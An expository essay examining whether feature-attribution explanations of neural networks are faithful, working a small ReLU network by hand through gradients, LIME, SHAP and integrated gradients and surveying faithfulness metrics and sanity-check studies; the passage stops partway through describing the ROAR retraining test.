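# Whether post-hoc explanations of neural network decisions can be trusted

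## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how is one computed?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decision, computed after training without changing the model. People want such accounts because the most accurate models are hard to interpret. A neural network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease may contain millions of learned numbers, and a specialist could not work out from reading them why a particular photograph got a high grade. A post-hoc explanation is shorter, and is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score meant to express how much it contributed to the output.

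Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a good example of a useful explanation. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the test posts. The explanation of one decision gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up an accident of the data that its accuracy did not reveal.

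This only works if the explanation is true of the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. If the scores had been an artefact of the explaining procedure, Ribeiro and colleagues would have tried to repair a fault that the classifier did not have. Researchers disagree considerably about how to measure faithfulness.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Mathematically, a trained network is a function f. It takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn), called features, and returns either a single score or one score for each possible class, in which case the class with the highest score is the decision. Training sets the constants inside f, which then stay fixed. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour at a single input, such as one patient or one loan application, while a global explanation describes it over a whole dataset. The methods here are local.

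The following network has three inputs:

g(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the standard non-linear element of modern networks. ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. So g rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. The third input has no effect. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, g computes "x1 or x2". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network whose inputs behave like x1 and x2 to show where popular explanation methods go wrong.

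At the input (1, 1, 1), g outputs 1. We know exactly how g computes this, but explanation methods do not all return the same three scores.

### Gradients and occlusion

In a linear model, f(x) = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, the weights show how much each feature matters. Plain gradients extend this idea to deep networks, which are not linear but can often be approximated well by a linear model close to one particular input. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when xi moves slightly and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this derivative for every pixel of an image and displayed the magnitudes as a picture called a saliency map. The whole map takes a single backward pass through the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016),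 in *Grad-CAM*, instead took the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and averaged it over each map to get one weight per map. They then added up the maps with these weights and set negative values to zero, which produced a coarse heat map of the regions that count in favour of the class.

Occlusion removes one feature of the input and measures how far the output falls. For images, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over the picture while monitoring the classifier's output. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture was still visible.

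A feature can't simply be removed from a network's input, though. Something has to replace the dog's face, and even grey pixels are input that the network processes. The baseline is the reference input, or set of background inputs, that stands in for a feature treated as absent. Occlusion and the other methods below need a baseline, but plain gradients don't.

The baseline for g is (0, 0, 0). At (1, 1, 1), x1 + x2 is 2, well into the flat part of the function, so a small change in x1 doesn't affect the output and the gradient is 0. Occlusion replaces x1 with 0, but g(0, 1, 1) is still 1 because x2 is enough on its own. The same is true of x2 by symmetry. Both methods therefore give x1 and x2 a score of 0, the same as x3, even though x1 and x2 together produce the output and x3 has no effect on it.

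Both zeros are correct, since the derivative is 0 and removing one feature doesn't change the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that gradients fail a minimal requirement, which is that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score. They use a one-variable example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the input is 0.

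### LIME

The obvious repair is to remove several features at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, does this at random. It begins by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and represents the input as a row of ones, one for each part. Then it draws perturbed copies by changing some of the ones to zeros, where a zero means that the word disappears or the patch turns grey. The model computes its output for every copy. Each copy gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, is a setting that the user chooses, so copies close to the original count for more. The last step is an ordinary weighted regression. LIME fits the linear model that minimises

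Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × (model's output − linear model's output)²

over all the copies, usually with a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients, and the coefficients are the explanation.

LIME is appealing because it needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model. In 2016, it took about ten minutes to explain one decision of a large image network, but it still became very popular. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

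The three features of g can be switched on and off in only eight ways, so we can include each combination once instead of sampling at random, and solve the regression by hand. Let D² be the number of features switched off. The coefficients of x1 and x2 are then both r/(1 + r), where r = exp(−1/σ²), and the coefficient of x3 is 0. With σ = 1, the coefficient of x1 is 0.27. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.02, close to the gradient's value, and as σ grows it approaches 1/2. It depends on σ because x1 only matters in the copies where x2 is off, and σ controls how much weight those copies get. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, in general, the region LIME explores is not guaranteed to extend beyond the flat part of the function.

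### Shapley values and SHAP

One could define a fair division of credit in advance instead of picking a kernel width. Cooperative game theory provides such a definition with the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the Shapley value as the basis of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

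Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present; v is the value function. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each feature with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

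With baseline (0, 0, 0), v(S) is the output of g when the features in S equal 1 and the rest equal 0. That output is 1 if S contains x1 or x2, and 0 otherwise. The three features can be added in six orders. In three of them, x1 comes before x2 and raises the output from 0 to 1. In the other three, the output is already 1 because x2 came first, so x1 adds nothing. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore 3/6, or 1/2. The value of x2 is also 1/2, and that of x3 is 0. Occlusion gave x1 and x2 zeros because either feature alone is enough to make the output 1, and the Shapley value splits the credit evenly between them for the same reason. The results differ because occlusion measures the effect of x1 only when x2 is present, while the Shapley value also counts the orders in which x1 is added before x2.

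The scores add up to 1, which is g(1, 1, 1) − g(0, 0, 0). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require missingness, which means that an absent feature gets no credit, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whichever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. They prove that among explanations of this additive form, only Shapley values have all three properties. A later thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves uniqueness after restricting consistency and adding a restricted form of symmetry.

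LIME with its usual weights does not have these properties. At σ = 1, the linear model it fits to g predicts 1.07 at the input (1, 1, 1), where the true output is 1. Lundberg and Lee also showed that the same regression returns Shapley values if we replace LIME's distance weights with a particular set of weights and drop the penalty on complexity. They named this version Kernel SHAP. For three features, the new weights are equal for all six partial combinations and infinite for "all on" and "all off", which forces the fit to be exact at those two. Solving the regression for g gives the correct Shapley values, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

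The computation can still be large because the formula runs over every subset of the features. There are 8 subsets for g and more than a billion for a table with 30 columns. In practice, programs often sample subsets or orders instead, which introduces estimation error, the difference between the value returned and the value the formula defines.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, get round saturation differently. Instead of one gradient at the input, they collect the gradients along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

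IGi(x) = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

For g, the points on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) are (α, α, α). The output along the line is 2α until α reaches 1/2, and 1 after that. The derivative with respect to x1 is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and its integral gives x1 a score of 1/2. Again x2 gets the same score and x3 gets 0. These scores also add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

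A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral in most of their applications, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With their formula, twenty equal steps on g give 0.45 for x1 and 0.45 for x2. The total of 0.90 is too low, and they recommend checking the total to catch such errors. Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, the method needs the model's gradients, but a few hundred gradient evaluations are enough even for an image with thousands of pixels.

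Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on g here because x1 and x2 play identical roles and have identical values, but the two methods canLead to different results for other inputs. If the input is (1, 3, 1) and the baseline is still zero, the Shapley values stay at 1/2 each, since either feature is still enough alone. Integrated gradients now give x1 1/4 and x2 3/4, because x2 changes three times as much as x1 while the function is rising. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over the function min(x1, x2) and concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They did argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to treat symmetric features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original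 uniqueness claims, and offer four replacements.

### What the baseline does to the numbers

The halves for g depend on using (0, 0, 0) for absent features, and nothing in the network requires that choice. An absent feature could instead stand for "some typical value", with v(S) defined as the average output when the features in S keep their present values and the others take their values from each of the eight binary inputs in turn. With no features present, the average is 3/4, because "x1 or x2" holds for six of the eight inputs. Once x1 or x2 is present, the average is 1. The first of the two to arrive now adds 1/4, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/8.

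Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional average, taken over inputs that follow the data distribution and share the values of the present features. They noted that this can be simplified to an average over background inputs, as above, if the features are independent. If the model is also linear, one can plug in the mean input instead of averaging. The table shows the Shapley values that each choice gives for g at (1, 1, 1).

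| What stands in for absent features | Output with none present | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average over all eight binary inputs | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| The mean input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional average, in data where x3 always equals x1 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The third row has zeros because g is not linear and has already reached 1 at the mean input, so there is nothing left to divide among the inputs. In the last row, x3 gets credit even though g does not use it. If x3 is always a copy of x1 in the data, then learning that x3 = 1 also reveals that x1 = 1, and the conditional average credits x3 for that information. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) works through a linear model with the same outcome and says it "can feel unnatural".

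Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the different set-ups give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless. That seems a little strong, because the theorem does settle how to divide the credit once v is given. But it doesn't settle which v to choose, and the differences in the table come entirely from that choice.

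Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used all zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background, and the expected letter frequencies for DNA. Zero is a poor default for tables of data, where its meaning can be arbitrary. For example, no person has a height of zero. The drawback of the mean is that a person of average height gets a score of 0 for height. This advice is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement. In the case of g, 1/2 and 1/8 are both correct because they answer different questions: 1/2 is a share of the rise from 0 to 1, and 1/8 is a share of the rise from 3/4 to 1.

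Other methods also require this choice. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 methods, including LIME, SHAP and occlusion, and found that three choices define each one: how to remove features, which model behaviour to track, and how to summarise the effects.

### Three meanings of "exact"

These methods rely heavily on sampling or fitting, which makes an exact method appealing, but "exact" has several quite different meanings in this field.

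"Exact" often means that a method computes a defined quantity without estimation error. The value 1/2 for g, summed over all the subsets, is exact in this sense, but the 0.45 from twenty integration steps is not. The 1/8 and the gradient's 0 are also exact. Exactness in this sense rules out error in the calculation, but it doesn't settle which definition to use.

In other work the word describes a proof about the model. If x1 is fixed at 1 and x2 and x3 can take any values between 0 and 1, then 1 − x1 − x2 equals −x2, which is never positive, so the ReLU returns 0 and g equals 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without a baseline or sampling. It shows that x1 alone is a sufficient feature set, meaning that fixing it at its current value guarantees the output for any values of the other features in that range. The same is true of x2. The guarantee fails if the range is extended to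 let x2 be −1, because g(1, −1, 0) = 0.

Some people mean that the model should be its own explanation. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Knab and colleagues list decision trees, linear regression and rule-based systems as models that are understandable by design, and note that these may predict less well than neural networks. Someone who deploys the rule "x1 or x2" in place of g has nothing left to approximate and needs no post-hoc explanation. This avoids the problem when a simple model predicts well enough.

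The problem with g returns in full for networks that are not simple. For one decision of a network that can be written on a single line, the score of x1 was 0, 0.27, 1/2, 1/8 or 1/12, depending on the method and the baseline. Which of these numbers, if any, is right? Would the score stay the same if LIME drew new random copies, the input shifted slightly, or someone trained the network a second time?

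## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

Deciding which score for x1 is right requires a standard, and the usual one is faithfulness. This differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a program that writes a short justification for each of a model's decisions. If the program was trained on justifications written by people, its output will resemble them regardless of how the model reached its decisions. The paper also describes a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences.

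Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't measure its faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the features that experts consider relevant fails for a similar reason. In the newsgroup example, an expert would have expected religious vocabulary, but the classifier relied on "Posting".

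Measuring whether explanations help people also doesn't establish whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust decisions with highlighted punctuation, and their own performance would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decisions.

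### Faithful or not, or faithful to a degree?

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests then in use, without necessarily endorsing them. All three fail for the small network g, where they are easy to check.

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** Suppose x3 always equals x1 in the data. A network that reads x3 in place of x1 then gives the same outputs as g on every example, but an explanation that treated the two networks alike would be wrong about one of them.
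- **Similar inputs with similar outputs have similar explanations.** At (0.5, 0.49, 1), g outputs 0.99 and the gradient for x1 is 1. At (0.5, 0.51, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient changes abruptly because g does.
- **Each part of the input contributes independently of the others.** In g, what x1 contributes depends on whether x2 is present.

Researchers mostly used assumptions about what faithfulness requires to show, with a single counterexample, that a method is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must deviate from the model on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. They would rather have researchers grade how faithful a method is, either for particular models and tasks or for regions of the input space, which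 can be as small as a single input.

Grading is sensible, but the argument for it has a small gap, because an explanation can leave something out without being wrong. For example, "If x1 is 1, g outputs 1 for any x2 and x3 between 0 and 1" is strictly true, even though it omits that setting x2 to 1 has the same effect. But we can't expect a short explanation to be true on every reading. The grade therefore depends on what we take the explanation to claim, and the measures researchers have proposed differ on this.

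### Infidelity

One can read a feature attribution as a set of predictions. If x1 has a score of 1/2, then removing x1 should lower the output by 1/2. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far such predictions are from the truth:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the user chooses. I·φ is the fall in output that the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. E is the average over the random changes, so an infidelity of 0 means the scores predicted every fall correctly.

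For g at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, removing a feature moves it from 1 to 0, so the predicted fall in the output is the sum of the removed features' scores. If we remove one feature at a time, the output never falls, so the best possible scores are all 0, and the Shapley values 1/2, 1/2 and 0 have an infidelity of 1/6. If we remove all three features together, the output falls by 1, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0. So does every other set of scores that adds up to 1, including 0, 0 and 1, which gives all the credit to the only feature that g ignores.

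Yeh and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of I. The table shows the results for g.

| How I changes the input | Scores with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| Moves one feature very slightly | 0, 0, 0 (the gradient) |
| Removes one feature | 0, 0, 0 (occlusion) |
| Removes all features | Any scores that add up to 1 |
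| Removes a random group, with the weights of Kernel SHAP | 1/2, 1/2, 0 (Shapley values) |
| Removes a random group, all eight groups being equally likely | 3/8, 3/8, −1/8 |

The last row comes from solving the least-squares problem by hand. It is strange because it gives x3 a negative score, even though x3 has no effect on g. The score of x1 has to predict no fall when x1 is removed alone and a share of a large fall when x1 and x2 are removed together, so 3/8 is a compromise. It is too high when only one of x1 and x2 is removed, and the negative score for x3 cancels some of the excess whenever x3 is removed too. Someone who trusted the measure would prefer these scores to the Shapley values, because their infidelity is 5/64 rather than 8/64. Yeh and colleagues warn that infidelity may not capture everything one wants from an explanation.

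### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations have no scores and only pick out a set of features, such as the words in a film review that made a model call it positive. Researchers call such a set a rationale. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write in this form:

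Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(all but R)

R is the rationale, and s is the probability that the model gives to the class it chose for the full input. Sufficiency measures how much s falls when the model sees only R. Low values are good because they indicate that the rationale alone is enough to support the decision. Comprehensiveness measures how much s falls when R is removed from the input. High values are good because they indicate that the decision depends on the rationale.

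We can apply both measures to g, using its output for s and setting removed features to 0. The rationale {x1} is perfectly sufficient, because 1 − g(1, 0, 0) = 0, but not comprehensive at all, because 1 − g(0, 1, 1) = 0. It is therefore faithful if it means "x1 was enough", but not if it means "the decision needed x1". For a network that computes "x1 and x2", such as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the results for {x1} are reversed. Removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so {x1} is fully comprehensive, but keeping only x1 also gives 0, so it is not sufficient.

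For g, the rationales {x1, x2} and {x1, x2, x3} each get the best possible value on both measures. Neither measure penalises a rationale for including features that do nothing, so comparisons only make sense between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues handled this by averaging over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%.

The measures conflict over {x1} because the features interact. If a model's output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature present, comprehensiveness is the sum of the contributions inside the rationale, and sufficiency is the sum of those outside it. The two add up to s(x) minus the output at the baseline, so whatever improves one improves the other by the same amount. The true contributions also have an infidelity of 0 for every choice of I, so an explanation that gives them comes out best on all three measures.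 For {x1} in g, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to 0 although the total to be explained is 1, because x2 can replace x1. Neural networks are useful largely because they can represent interactions like this one, so we should expect the measures to conflict on them.

### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of how faithfulness measures differ, in which each measure combines three parts. A distribution of comparisons determines which altered inputs the model processes and how often. An assessment rule scores each of the model's responses, and an aggregation rule combines the scores into one number.

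For infidelity, the comparisons are the inputs x − I, the mark is the negative squared error of the prediction, and the aggregation rule is the average. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the rationale, and the mark is the fall in probability. Sufficiency also uses a single comparison, the rationale alone, but a fall in probability lowers the mark.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this way. Some are closely related. One popular measure for images has the same assessment rule as comprehensiveness but removes more and more of the top-ranked regions and averages the falls. Another, faithfulness correlation, compares predicted with actual falls, as infidelity does, but combines them into a correlation coefficient. If every score is double what it should be, the infidelity gets worse but the correlation stays the same. The scheme covers only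 measures that query a fixed model, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model without certain features.

They also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a function of four features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three sets of feature scores for this output. Infidelity is measured here by removing one feature at a time, and the rationale is the two features with the highest scores.

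| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation A correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Features 2 and 3 alone produce an output of 7. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output the most. The function isn't especially odd, since adding a feature never lowers its output. A company free to choose the measure could present any of the three explanations as the most faithful.

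Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete because it calls for an accurate claim about the model without specifying what the claim is. A rationale can mean that the decision depends on the selected features or that those features are enough to produce it, and a list of scores can be a set of predictions, a ranking, or just a way of picking the top few features. They note that Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar view in 2021, calling the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposing to judge an explanation by the causal story that people read into it. On this account, the choice between measures depends on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues work through one case, the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants.

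### Do the disagreements show that the measures are unreliable?

Shanklin and colleagues quote two harsher conclusions from 2025. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wrote that some faithfulness measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues doubted that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity. If tests meant to measure the same property give conflicting results, at least some of them must be bad tests. One known source of error is that deleting words or pixels creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange and not because it has lost information.

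For g, though, error can't explain the conflict. We know the whole function and computed both values exactly, and {x1} is still sufficient but not comprehensive. Shanklin and colleagues are therefore right that conflicting results don't by themselves show that a measure is unreliable.

Their argument shows that each formula defines its own quantity, but not that every such quantity deserves to be called faithfulness. Infidelity with all features removed at once fits their scheme, yet it gives the best possible score to an explanation that credits only x3. They also concede that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, could be part of either the claim or the measuring procedure, depending on the setting. It seems fair to side with the sceptics when the choice belongs to the procedure. If a heat map looks faithful when grey squares cover the pixels and unfaithful when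 a blur does, and its users never meant to claim anything about grey squares, then the measure is unreliable for their purpose. Conflict between two versions of sufficiency is therefore a bad sign, unlike conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which is to be expected.

### A good fit on average can be wrong about the case at hand

The choice of comparisons matters most to someone who wants to understand one decision. A low average error over LIME's whole neighbourhood of altered inputs doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds for the person reading it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) separates average error from whether the explanation holds for that person. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation names the applicant's income and low debt. If the model refuses 2% of the other applicants who match on those two conditions,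 the explanation has a relevance error of 0.02.

More formally, let w be a linear explanation of the decision f(x), let z be a random input from the neighbourhood of x, and let ℓ be a squared error, scaled so that a wrong yes-or-no decision counts as 1. The two quantities are:

Fidelity error = E[ ℓ(w·z, f(z)) ]

Relevance error = E[ ℓ(f(z), f(x)) given that w·z = w·x ]

The fidelity error averages the misfit over the whole neighbourhood. The relevance error covers only inputs that the explanation does not distinguish from the reader's own. The relevance error resembles sufficiency, except that the other features take many values instead of one baseline value.

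The explanation "g outputs 1 exactly when x1 is 1" is wrong for two of the eight binary inputs, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so its fidelity error is 1/4 if all eight are equally likely. Its relevance error at (1, 1, 1) is 0, because g always outputs 1 when x1 is 1. An explanation can also have a low fidelity error and a high relevance error. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1, and its decision at (1, 1, 1) is explained by "the output is always 0". This explanation is right for seven of the eight inputs but wrong about the one decision the reader asked about, and its relevance error is 7/8.

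Koriche and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the explanation to reproduce the model's output at x, which they call anchoring. They can then prove a bound:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−λ))^k × fidelity error

Here k is the maximum number of features in the explanation, and λ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around x. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), so the inputs that match x on all k features make up at least (1 + e^(−λ))^(−k) of the neighbourhood. An anchored explanation that was badly wrong on these inputs would therefore also have a poor average fit. With five features and λ = 1, the factor (1 + e^(−λ))^k is about 4.8. The converse does not hold, since the explanation of g has perfect relevance despite a poor average fit.

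They then trained small neural networks on 16 public datasets and explained ten decisions of each, using at most five features per explanation. They compared LIME with a solver that looks for the best average fit among anchored explanations. LIME's linear model did not reproduce the network's output in any of the 160 cases, and in seven of the 80 classification cases it missed by more than half the distance between the two classes. On new random inputs, LIME had the better average fit on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 and tied on the other. On the Nomao dataset, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against the solver's 0.227, but its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225. A relevance error of 0.405 means that the network made the opposite decision on about 40% of the inputs that were indistinguishable, under LIME's explanation, from the one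 being explained.

The results for single datasets are noisy, since each averages ten widely varying decisions, but the direction is very consistent. More data didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, the solver with 100 random inputs had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000.

Relevance error is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, a grade for the explanation of a single decision. But it still depends on the neighbourhood, and this one is rather artificial. Koriche and colleagues split attributes such as income into several yes-or-no columns and flip each column independently, so a random applicant can belong to two income bands at once, or to none. They leave neighbourhoods that follow the real data to future work. For now, a relevance error of 2% describes applicants drawn from this artificial neighbourhood, and the rate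 among the bank's real applicants could be quite different.

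## What have tests of faithfulness found?

Researchers have tested explanation methods in three main ways: randomizing the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, deleting the highest-ranked features and retraining the model, and building a model in which they already know how much each feature contributes. The results are not always consistent. Plain gradients, for example, do well when the weights are randomized but no better than chance when the features are deleted.

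### Randomising the model

If someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, an explanation of the network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

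Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from gradients and Grad-CAM but hardly affected those from Guided Backprop, even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed.

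The small network g shows one way that Guided Backprop's scores can fail to reflect the weights. At (0.2, 0.3, 1), the gradient for x1 is 1. But g subtracts its ReLU, so the signal that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass is −1. Guided Backprop sets this to zero, and every feature gets a score of 0. The scores would still be 0 with any other weights inside the ReLU. In image networks, the maps mostly trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

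Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiply each score by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are. The sign shows whether a pixel counted for or against the class and does depend on the weights, but someone who looks only at the outline won't see that the signs have changed.

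Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) fits this pattern. Of the eight methods it compares, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

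Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and two similar maps could both be correct. They designed tasks for which correct maps of the two networks had to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the second task it highlighted only the espresso.

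This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model, although the evidence is only example images for two methods. The result is little help in explaining a network's decisions about ordinary photographs, because Guided Backprop gives nearly the same map for them whether or not the network has learned anything.

The randomisation test is also a bad way to rank explanation methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with an occlusion test that replaced parts of an image with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output score backwards through the layers, did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on the occlusion test.

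Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, noise passes the test. They prove that a common index of image similarity reaches almost its lowest value when one of the maps is independent noise, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks look rather like noise. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the early layers unchanged, and if the early layers don't respond to a feature, the later layers can't either. For example, if we randomise only the output weight of g, the feature x3 still has no effect, so a correct explanation must give it a score of 0 both before and after. An explanation that wrongly gave x3 a new random score each time would look more sensitive to the model.

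The same thing happened in real networks. After the upper layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, were randomised, the maps still highlighted hats, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, but not the lake or the grass. Randomising a layer of ResNet-34, whose connections can skip layers, left even the class scores correlated with the originals.

Passing a randomisation test says very little about whether an explanation is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between explanations from before and after randomising a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Random noise would also have had low similarity. Failing the test is more informative, provided the randomisation changed what the model responds to.

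### Removing features and retraining

Tests such as comprehensiveness delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, but the output may fall only because the damaged input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information therefore remained in the images, and most of the fall occurred because they were unlike the original network's training data.

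Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to train again after every deletion:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
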